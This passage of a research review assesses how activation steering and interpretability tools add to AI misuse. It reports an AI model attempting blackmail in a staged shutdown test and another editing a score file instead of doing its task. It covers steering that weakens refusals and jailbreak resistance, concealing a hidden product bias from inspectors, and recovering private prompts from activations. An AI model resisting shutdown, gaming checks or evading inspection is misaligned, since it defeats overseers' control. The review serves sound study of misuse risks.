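Even where steering isn't cheaper than other methods, it could add to misuse by being more precise. Precision can mean at least four things, and how useful each is depends on who is misusing the model.

An intervention is selective to the extent that it changes only the intended behaviour. Someone who removes refusals from their own copy of a model wants it to stay knowledgeable, but probably doesn't mind if it becomes ruder. Someone who secretly alters a model that other people use has more reason to avoid side effects, because the users may notice them.

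Coherence is whether the output stays readable and on topic. The experiments with noise showed that a private user can discard broken answers and try again, but a scammer can't do this if the chatbot writes directly to victims.

Reliability is how often the intervention works on requests, subjects and languages that its maker didn't test. It matters far more to someone running a service with thousands of users than to someone with one question.

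A change to a model is concealed if ordinary tests miss it. An operator who wants to mislead customers needs concealment, but it is of no use to people who misuse their own copy of a model, because they have nobody to hide the change from.

### Prompting against steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The goal was to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept into their replies to ordinary requests. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

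An AI judge gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it expressed the concept (C), how well it addressed the request (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, for fluency, expressing the concept and addressing the request, and it is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent reply that clearly expresses the concept but barely addresses the request gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. An otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept gets 0. An average of 1 can mean that every reply was mediocre, or that half were perfect and half failed. The score measures coherence and the strength of the effect, but not concealment or most side effects.

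Prompting averaged 0.894 and full fine-tuning 0.676, though the researchers fully fine-tuned only the smaller model, and for just 20 of the concepts. The best steering method averaged 0.543. The usual method, which takes the difference between two mean activations, averaged 0.239, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features averaged 0.165. With every steering method, stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the request. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result for sparse autoencoders, arguing in its subtitle that they can outperform simple baselines.

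Steering methods that involve training have since improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests the same 500 concepts and reports scores of 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" and 0.914 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. These scores aren't comparable with the original ones because the replies were shorter and the test requests were different.

### Flow-based steering

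In May 2026, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, reported the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on this benchmark. An ordinary steering vector pushes every token's activation the same way in a single step. Their method, FLAS, uses an extra network that takes in the current activation *h* and a short description of the concept *c*, and calculates a direction *v* for each token. It moves the activation part of the way, recalculates the direction from the new position, and repeats:

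hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

T is the total strength, N is the number of steps (usually three), and tₖ is how far along the process is. If *v* never changed, the steps would add up to T · v, which is ordinary steering with α = T. In practice, *v* changed a good deal. The cosine similarity between the pushes applied to different tokens averaged 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. Using only one step lowered the score on the 2B model from 1.015 to 0.837.

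Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on concepts that they had held out of its training:

| Model | Prompting | FLAS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.762 | 1.015 | 0.253 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.091 | 1.113 | 0.022 |

The lead is large on the 2B model but could easily be chance on the 9B model. The 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the 2B model extends about 0.05 either side of its score, and the uncertainty on the 9B model is probably similar. The researchers also took the prompting scores from earlier papers. The original list of held-out concepts isn't public, so they drew their own 100, and the two methods were probably tested on different concepts.

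Once someone has trained the extra network, a user only has to describe a concept, without collecting examples or tuning the steering strength, so steering takes much less skill than it used to. But prompting also takes only a description, and it requires no training run. FLAS overtook prompting only once its training set had grown to somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and each base model needs its own network.

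### Counting the side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using a wider set of tests. It combined eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method produced a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects.

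After building the methods in English, they also ran them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the 2B model. The effects and losses are changes on scales from 0 to 2, and the last column is the share of the overall improvement that remained in the other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept (English) | Loss of relevance (English) | Loss of fluency (English) | Improvement kept in other languages |
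|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS steering | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR, a recent method, learns a direction for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It had the strongest effect in English, but it reduced relevance more than four times as much as prompting did. FLAS expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting but reduced relevance six times as much. The disagreement with Jin and colleagues may come partly from the training data, since Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts instead of about 16,000.

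The combined measure weights all eleven side effects equally, which suits a developer better than it suits someone who wants harmful answers. That person would count weaker refusals as a benefit and care most about losses of fluency, relevance and knowledge. Prompting still does best on the relevance and fluency measures in the table.

As a control, Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training examples, so that the resulting vector had no particular connection with the concept. On the 2B model, this vector raised the overall score by less than 0.1. Random directions can sometimes stop a model from refusing, but they rarely make it talk about a chosen subject.

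### Side effects that appear only under attack

Tests for side effects can also miss important ones. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity, their word for selectivity. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means that it does so even under unusual conditions, such as a jailbreak.

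They used steering to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and adapted all the methods to try to preserve a related behaviour, refusing requests that really were harmful. For the jailbreak test, they combined 25 known jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests.

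These are the results for the difference-of-means method. The safety scores run from 0 to 1 and come from the classifier Llama Guard 2.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on direct harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
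| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering mostly passed the tests of general and control specificity. Exceptions included a method that cut Qwen's score on a knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33. But all five methods made all four models easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé report losses of up to 55% of the original score. The largest absolute loss was 0.30, on Llama 3.1 8B.

They suggest that a jailbreak text makes a harmful request's activations resemble those of a harmless one. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would then also make it more likely to answer the harmful one. Their evidence is another two-dimensional map of the activations, so it is only suggestive.

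The study didn't test prompting or fine-tuning in the same way, so it doesn't show that steering is less selective than either. It supports Xiong and colleagues' finding that a weakened model can look safe when tested with direct requests. A supplier could therefore hide the change from any buyer who didn't also try jailbreaks.

### Which behaviours steering can change

The *AxBench* concepts also cover only some of what a misuser might want. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes them as narrow concepts that a writer can insert into a text, such as mentions of a landmark. Flattery and short-sightedness are different because an ordinary reply may already contain some of either, and changing them means changing how the model answers rather than adding a topic.

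Steering compares better with prompting on tendencies like these. Bas and Novak found that it slightly outscored prompting on personality traits and also on undesirable behaviours such as deception and manipulation, where it scored 71.3 out of 100, compared with 69.4 for prompting. For character types such as pirates and vegan advocates, steering scored only 67.1, compared with 88.7 for prompting. They conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge that the model isn't already using. Results for formatting were mixed, since double spacing was easy to steer and capital letters were not.

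*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) supports this division. Its new steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models, but prompting still did better on the *AxBench* concepts. A benchmark that tests whether a model mentions given subjects therefore probably understates how well steering can change attitudes.

Bas and Novak report the largest gain for hallucination (making things up), where steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. Someone who wanted a model to mislead its users might value that, but the figure may partly reflect broken output. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting, and a judge could easily count a confused, irrelevant answer as a hallucination. The prompts were also simple role descriptions, so more careful prompting might have narrowed the gap.

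### Broad effects from a narrow vector

Steering can also change far more than the person using it intended. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering does the same. They computed the average difference between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, added this vector to the original model, and gave it harmful requests that were mostly unrelated to code.

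Six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters originally gave coherent harmful answers to 0 to 3% of the requests in one of two test sets. This rose to 1 to 22% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and was 11 to 58% under steering with vectors derived from that fine-tuning. Steering had a larger effect than the fine-tuning on every model. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause comparable increases, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the effect.

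The steered models' harmful answers also contained less stray code. On Qwen3.5 27B, the average score for unrequested code-related content was 40 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 11 under steering. In a separate series of steering runs on that model, the share of harmful answers peaked at 37%. At twice that steering strength, it fell to 0%, but only because almost all the text had become incoherent.

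"Misalignment" is a broad word for these measurements, because both test sets consist of harmful requests and the results mainly show that the models stopped refusing across many subjects. Other work cited by Cao and colleagues is closer to the original meaning of the word. In that work, a vector for writing vulnerable code also produced harmful replies to unrelated open-ended questions.

This method adds little for someone who only wants harmful answers. Making the vector requires fine-tuning a model first, and fine-tuning directly on harmful answers had a much higher success rate in Arditi and colleagues' experiment, though on a different model and test. For someone who wants to plant flaws in code secretly, the harmful answers are an unwanted side effect, because a coding assistant that starts answering questions about weapons attracts attention. Fine-tuning had the same side effect on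 most of the models, so neither method is selective here.

The finding matters more for concealment, because the model would pass a safety test of its weights alone. Cao and colleagues, like Xiong and colleagues, recommend testing the model with steering switched on.

### A chatbot that secretly favours one product

Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant on an open-weight model and takes undisclosed payments from the maker of a coffee machine. It wants the assistant to recommend this machine more often than its quality justifies, without customers noticing. The company needs all four kinds of precision to do this, although it doesn't need to remove any refusals. Wu and colleagues warn of this type of risk, noting that better control over outputs could help people manipulate information.

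The company could put a hidden instruction before every conversation, fine-tune the model, or steer it. None of the experiments above tested secret product promotion, so these ratings are estimates based on how the methods performed with other behaviours.

| | Hidden instruction | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | High, since the company can limit it to coffee machines | Moderate, depending on the training examples | Low if the vector is always on |
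| Coherence | Close to normal | Close to normal | Close to normal only at low strength |
| Reliability | High, including in other languages | High | Varies widely between methods |
| Concealment | The text can leak | The weights differ from the public ones | No text to leak and no change to the weights |

The main difficulty with steering is making it selective. The company needs the assistant not to mention the machine when a customer asks about shoes. An instruction can set that condition in a sentence, but a fixed vector affects every reply. The company could apply the vector only in conversations about coffee, but that takes extra software and still doesn't make the recommendation sound natural. Steering also probably can't supply the machine's name, price and features if the model hasn't learned them, whereas an instruction can list them.

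Steering does allow fine adjustment. The company could raise the strength gradually until the assistant mentioned the machine slightly more often, and Yang and colleagues note that prompting has no equivalent control. But the company could also try several wordings of an instruction, count the recommendations each one produces, and keep the wording with the right effect. Steering might be better suited to changing the assistant's general attitude than to making it name a particular product. A vector for enthusiasm or flattery could make the assistant's sales talk warmer, while an instruction told it which product to recommend.

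Steering is easier to conceal than prompting or fine-tuning. Users sometimes persuade a chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions, which would expose an instruction to favour a sponsor's product. Fine-tuning leaves no such text, but an inspector could detect it by comparing the weights with the public version. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning also leaves readable traces in a model's activations. Steering adds no instructions and doesn't change the weights, so these checks would not reveal it, but an inspector could find it by examining the software that runs the model.

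This advantage is limited, because a company that decides what an inspector sees can hide an instruction as easily as a vector. Steering helps mainly when someone else can see the prompts, when the model might reveal them, or when an inspector checks only the weights. An instruction would also work on a closed model hosted by another company, which the company using it couldn't steer.

A test that counts recommendations works equally well against all three methods. Suppose there are five equally good machines, an honest assistant would recommend each 20% of the time, and the altered one recommends the sponsor's machine 35% of the time. A customer who asks once can't tell the difference. A tester who asks 20 times expects 4 recommendations of the sponsor's machine from an honest assistant and 7 from the altered one, a gap of only 1.7 standard deviations. With 100 questions, the tester expects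 20 and 35, a gap of 3.75 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The tester has to know the honest rate, but for an open-weight model they can measure it by asking an unaltered copy the same questions. Standard tests of knowledge or refusals would probably miss the bias whichever method the company used.

Crude methods are nearly useless for making a model recommend one particular coffee machine while otherwise behaving normally. Many different disturbances can stop a model from refusing, because the misuser only needs one behaviour to fail, but very few would produce a specific recommendation. Adding noise might change which machine the assistant picks, but it is as likely to favour a competitor. The company could test thousands of random vectors and keep one that happened to help, though a vector selected that way would no longer be an undirected disturbance. Filling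 the input with favourable reviews might work, but only because the reviews are about the product, which makes them a long and conspicuous version of the hidden instruction.

The premise that steering achieves nothing beyond crude methods is therefore much weaker for this kind of harm than for the loss of refusals. The same probably applies to a political slant, flattery that keeps users talking, and deliberately planted errors, since each requires a particular change in behavior rather than a general breakdown. Steering may still add little misuse capability in these cases, because the operator could already have requested the change in a sentence or two of instructions.

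## What reading a model's internals gives to a misuser

The baseline for a tool that reads a model's internals is what a misuser could learn by asking the model questions or watching its outputs. Crude methods, such as flooding a model or adding noise to its activations, can't serve as that baseline because they can change what the model does but don't show what it represents.

Most people who can read a model's activations are running their own copy on their own prompts, so they already know the input and can ask the model anything. Reading the activations helps them misuse the model only if it reveals something they couldn't learn from their prompts or the model's answers, such as another person's private text, the subject of another person's training data, or which activations to alter.

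### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which applies a model's final conversion into tokens to an earlier layer, works poorly in early layers because they represent concepts along different directions from the last one. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens to correct for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as finding the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later, even if the model never says them. They build it in three steps:

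1. They consider a tiny change to one token's activation at layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors for that token and every later one.
2. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian, describes it completely.
3. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is doing in that prompt. Averaging over token positions and 1,000 prompts leaves mostly the general tendency.

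In symbols, with E for the average over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's standard rescaling, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the list of the most probable tokens.

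In a simplified example with invented numbers, raising one entry of the activation by 0.01 changes the score for "spider" by +0.04 in one prompt, +0.03 in another and −0.01 in a third. The average change is +0.02, or 2 per unit. If this entry is 3 in a new prompt, it adds 6 to the score for "spider", whether or not the model is about to output the word.

Gurnee and colleagues mostly used Anthropic's own models. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were noise, but those from later layers often included words for things that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, it ignored them without comment, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, the lens showed "manipulation".

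The best-known result comes from a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant. In the scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional". The team then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to testing and pretence. After that, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

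In 71% of runs, the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested, so anyone reading its reasoning would have found it without the lens. The lens added an earlier sign of the suspicion, and possibly a sign of it in runs where the model never mentioned a test.

### Replication and doubts

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, and he received an advance draft. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that models keep intermediate reasoning steps in a kind of shared working memory and that the lens gives approximate access to it.

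Nanda and two of his students also tried the experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They replicated the results for several languages and for misspelled words. Swapping concepts weakly affected what the model reported about itself. For facts that take two steps to recall, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the result didn't clearly show that the model used that step. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, though he thinks the team's own mistakes or a weaker model may be the cause.

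He expects the lens to produce many false positives and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of some readouts, that the lens can identify only concepts with a single-token name, and that well-practised behaviour may not show up in it.

Nanda also questions the blackmail result. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write the word, and not having written that it is in a test may itself change how the model continues. He still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the later rate of 7%, about four of those runs should have included blackmail attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This is moderate evidence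 for the original interpretation, though the runs where the model didn't mention a test may differ in other ways.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, were also impressed. They and their colleagues call the discovery of unspoken content extraordinary in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their main reservations concern the comparison with the human brain. For example, they wanted better evidence that concepts enter the model's workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way they do in people. These doubts have little bearing on misuse, because a readout can be useful whether or not it resembles conscious thought.

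The lens matters to a misuser because it takes little data and compute to build. Nanda reports that averaging over 10 prompts works almost as well as averaging over 1,000. His team built a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight data-centre processors. Anthropic has released code, and ready-made lenses for some open-weight models are available online. So anyone who can run an open-weight model can probably also use a lens to read its internals.

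### Recovering private text

Some systems send or store activations instead of text, partly because people wrongly assume that nobody can turn the activations back into words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives every prompt a different activation at its last token. In principle, the activation therefore identifies the exact prompt.

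The proof uses the same property of smooth functions as the proof about steered states, but compares two ordinary prompts. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that give them different activations. It follows that the weights giving both prompts the same activation form a set with no volume, so a randomly initialised model has zero probability of having such weights. Each step of ordinary training can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so the result still holds after training.

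The theorem doesn't account for rounding on real computers, so the team also looked for collisions directly. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on several models and found none. In a harder test, they added every possible next token to ten prompts with unusually similar activations, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Storing the weights at lower precision didn't produce collisions either, including on a model with 70 billion parameters.

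Injectivity alone doesn't make recovery practical, because there are far too many possible prompts to check. But each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an algorithm can recover a prompt one token at a time. With Llama 3.1's 128,000-token vocabulary, recovering ten tokens this way requires checking at most about 1.3 million candidates instead of about 10^51. The team's algorithm needed far fewer, about 270 per token.

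It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered all 50 test prompts of 10 tokens from a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, but took about nine minutes each. At that speed, a 2,000-token document would take about 30 hours.

A later experiment suggests that even imperfect recovery can expose the important content of a prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower method on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% when the program checked more candidates. Most errors were in common function words, while words that carried content were recovered almost perfectly. The program could also detect its mistakes without access to the original prompt.

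Other researchers have recovered longer texts. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering sensitive prompts of up to 4,112 tokens and tests its methods on medical dialogues and coding help. Adding noise to the activations didn't prevent the recovery of text with a similar meaning, even when the noise made the model much less useful.

All of this is useful only to someone who can get another person's activations. The exact method also needs the model's weights and the activations for every token, since Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. A company that hosts a model could easily meet these conditions, but it usually has the prompts already.

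The risk is greatest in systems that use activations to keep text private. In split inference, a user's device runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies a server that runs its layers correctly but also tries to reconstruct the user's prompt from the activations. An attacker could also get activations from leaked caches of intermediate results or from programming interfaces that return them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) considers devices that run a model locally, where an attacker who can infer an activation from physical signals could try to reconstruct the prompt's meaning.

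Asking the model about another user's conversation normally fails because the model has no access to it. Reading the replies that user receives is a better baseline. A reply about adjusting an insulin dose makes the user's question fairly obvious, though it may not contain their name or medical history. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) studies how to infer a user's prompt from a single reply, or a company's hidden instructions from several.

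An observer who sees the model's probabilities for every possible next token has much more information than one who sees only the words of the reply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that these probabilities also identify the prompt, and cites several studies in which researchers trained programs to recover text from them. But people who intercept an ordinary chat see only the reply, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that methods based on outputs are usually approximate. Reading activations can give the exact prompt, so it adds the most for someone who can intercept activations but not text, and nothing for someone who can already intercept the text.

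### Learning what somebody trained a model on

Companies sometimes publish a fine-tuned model but keep the training data secret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an outsider could learn about the data by comparing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. The tests used 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice.

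The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these average differences into words and also used them as steering vectors. When they steered the model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks. An agent based on GPT-5 then used this evidence to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded its guesses from 1 to 5.

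| Evidence available to the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or more) | Details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, given that the chat-only agent had ten times as many prompts. Training only on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats, and the activation differences revealed this without any questions being put to the model. But chatting worked very well on models trained to play a guessing game, because they openly described the game.

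Minder and colleagues warn that these traces are probably much stronger than those in ordinary models. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace, and fine-tuning on a somewhat wider subject left a weaker one. Mixing in just one unrelated text for every ten training texts reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2, though some models learned the intended false facts less well.

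The Jacobian lens gave a similar result on a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readouts even when the prompt was a simple multiplication problem, while the logit lens showed neither word. Nanda was impressed, but he suspects that such artificial training can make a model represent the narrow subject of that training all the time.

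A competitor could use activation differences to learn the general subject of a company's secret training data, if the company had published the weights and the training was narrow. This would often reveal little, because the subject may be obvious from the model's purpose, as with a customer-service model. Recovering customers' records would be far more harmful, but the study tested only whether the agent could identify a topic and some of its details. The method also requires the model's weights from before and after the training, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

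Reading a model's internals may also reveal something about its safety training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of small Qwen models. One model in each pair went straight into safety training, while the other trained on 1,000 harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. Afterwards, both refused almost every harmful request in a standard test. During later training on more harmful examples, the model with the earlier exposure initially lost its refusals faster.

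The Jacobian lens showed slightly more words for harmful goals and methods in the models with the earlier exposure. The largest average difference was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in nine or ten lists. The words are of no practical use. For example, for requests about stealing logins and deceiving people, the lens showed "credentials" and "phishing", which anyone making the request would already know.

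A misuser who wants to know which open-weight model would lose its refusals most easily could fine-tune each candidate on a few harmful examples and test it, which is cheap for models of this size. Yang, Yan and colleagues present the lens partly as a way to avoid such trials, but they don't show that it would save a misuser much money or effort.

### Finding what to alter

Tools for reading a model's internals could also reduce the work needed to steer it. Building a steering vector usually requires examples with and without the behaviour, and a new set for each behaviour. The Jacobian lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, already labelled with a word, so nobody has to collect examples for each concept.

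Editing these directions can also change what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model normally answers 8, but when the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. A single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. A user could get the same answers by asking about China, so the experiment is better evidence of how the model works than of any new capability for misuse.

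Some behaviour didn't respond to this kind of edit. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the wrong language and chose a French author, but it still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who found the right word in a readout could therefore change what the model says about a subject but fail to change the behaviour they were targeting.

Nanda adds that errors in the lens probably matter more for editing activations than for reading them. A person can ignore a few irrelevant words in a readout, but an edit based on an inaccurate direction may remove only part of the intended concept and disturb something else. In his experiments on how Qwen interprets ambiguous sentences, removing the directions that the lens had found was largely ineffective. Pushing the activations away from those directions had an effect, but this carries a greater risk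 of disrupting the model in other ways. Bas and Novak found that the separation between two sets of activations hardly predicted steering success, which also shows that a concept can be easy to read but hard to control.

Better tools for reading a model's internals would save a misuser little effort in removing refusals. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, which is already a simple form of reading, and this step was quick and took little compute.

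Reading a model's internals might help more with behaviour that a misuser can't easily describe in a prompt or illustrate with examples. The blackmail experiment is the closest case, because the readouts suggested which concepts to remove. But the experiment shows only that the model became more willing to attempt blackmail in a staged scenario. Someone who wanted a blackmail letter could ask a model that doesn't refuse such requests to write one.

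To measure how much the lens helps a misuser, researchers would have to give two groups the same model, budget and target behaviour, and let only one group use the lens. The other could use prompts, fine-tuning and ordinary steering vectors. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with other interpretability tools but didn't test whether it helps people misuse a model.

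## Whether results on small models hold for large ones

Researchers run most steering experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but many people seeking to misuse a model would prefer a much larger one. Results on small models can make a new tool look less important than it would be on a large one, for two reasons. Small models may be easier to overwhelm, so flooding or noise could defeat refusals that would hold on a large model. They also know less, so their harmful answers are usually less useful. If steering became weaker as models grew, however, results on small models could overstate its importance.

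### An audit of six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B. They built difference-of-means vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They avoided behaviours explicitly connected to refusal because they wanted to know whether ordinary steering accidentally affects safety.

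The team put the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to each model, first directly and then inside two simple prompt templates from earlier research, prefix injection and refusal suppression. An AI judge classified the answers. The team left incomprehensible answers out of the attack success rate, but these seldom made up more than 5% of the total.

In the paper's main example, Qwen 14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when the team combined steering with a simple attack. The largest rise the paper reports from steering in any condition is 57 percentage points, so this model must have answered at least 23% of harmful requests under the attack alone. Some of the increase from 4% to 80% therefore came from the attack prompt.

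The 42% figure is harder to interpret. The caption attributes it to steering alone, but the main text says that steering usually changed the success rate of direct requests by less than 15 points. It may be an outlier, or it may come from one of the prompt attacks.

The averages are a better guide to whether model size mattered. This table shows how many percentage points the success rate moved, up or down, on average across all nine behaviours and every steering strength.

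| Model | Direct requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more affected. In the table, the effect grew with every step in size under refusal suppression. Under prefix injection it peaked at 14 billion parameters and then fell, and for direct requests it showed no upward trend with size. The three 7-billion-parameter models differ almost fivefold under prefix injection, so the model family may matter as much as size. The evidence on size comes from four models in one family, each tested once.

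Still, the larger Qwen models were clearly not immune. With the three vectors the team checked, the 14B and 32B models also stayed within about 3 points of their normal scores on a broad knowledge test. The audit doesn't include random vectors, so it can't show whether the gap between steering and crude methods grows with model size.

### How the vectors overlap with refusal

To explain why vectors for unrelated behaviours affected safety, Li and colleagues compared each one with the model's refusal direction, which they found using Arditi and colleagues' method. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed partly against the refusal direction and raised the attack success rate, while vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly along it and lowered the rate. A behaviour's name therefore did not reliably indicate how its vector would affect safety.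 The pattern also held for harmless requests, which the model refused less often with the self-awareness vector and much more often with the anti-LGBTQ vector.

Under prefix injection, the correlation between a vector's alignment with refusal and its effect on the success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95 for every model except Qwen 3B, where it was close to zero. But Qwen 3B had a correlation of −0.94 under refusal suppression. The near-zero correlation may only reflect how little Qwen 3B's success rate changed under prefix injection.

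The team also fitted a line for each model, relating alignment to the change in success rate. The line became steeper as the Qwen models grew, which they take as evidence that larger models are more sensitive. However, under prefix injection, the 32B model's line was slightly steeper than the 14B model's, although steering changed the 32B model's success rate much less on average. A line can become steeper because the vectors' alignments are smaller, even if their effects aren't larger.

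To test whether the overlap caused the effect, the team removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues did with tampered vectors. On the models above 3 billion parameters, this usually reduced the change in success rate by 15 to 25%. For Qwen 14B under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

So the overlap with this one direction caused some of the effect, but about four fifths remained without it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the part they removed. The strong correlation fits the first explanation, since a vector that points against one refusal direction may also point against others. An operator who steers a large model can't make an ordinary vector safe by subtracting a single direction.

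### Whether steering weakens with size

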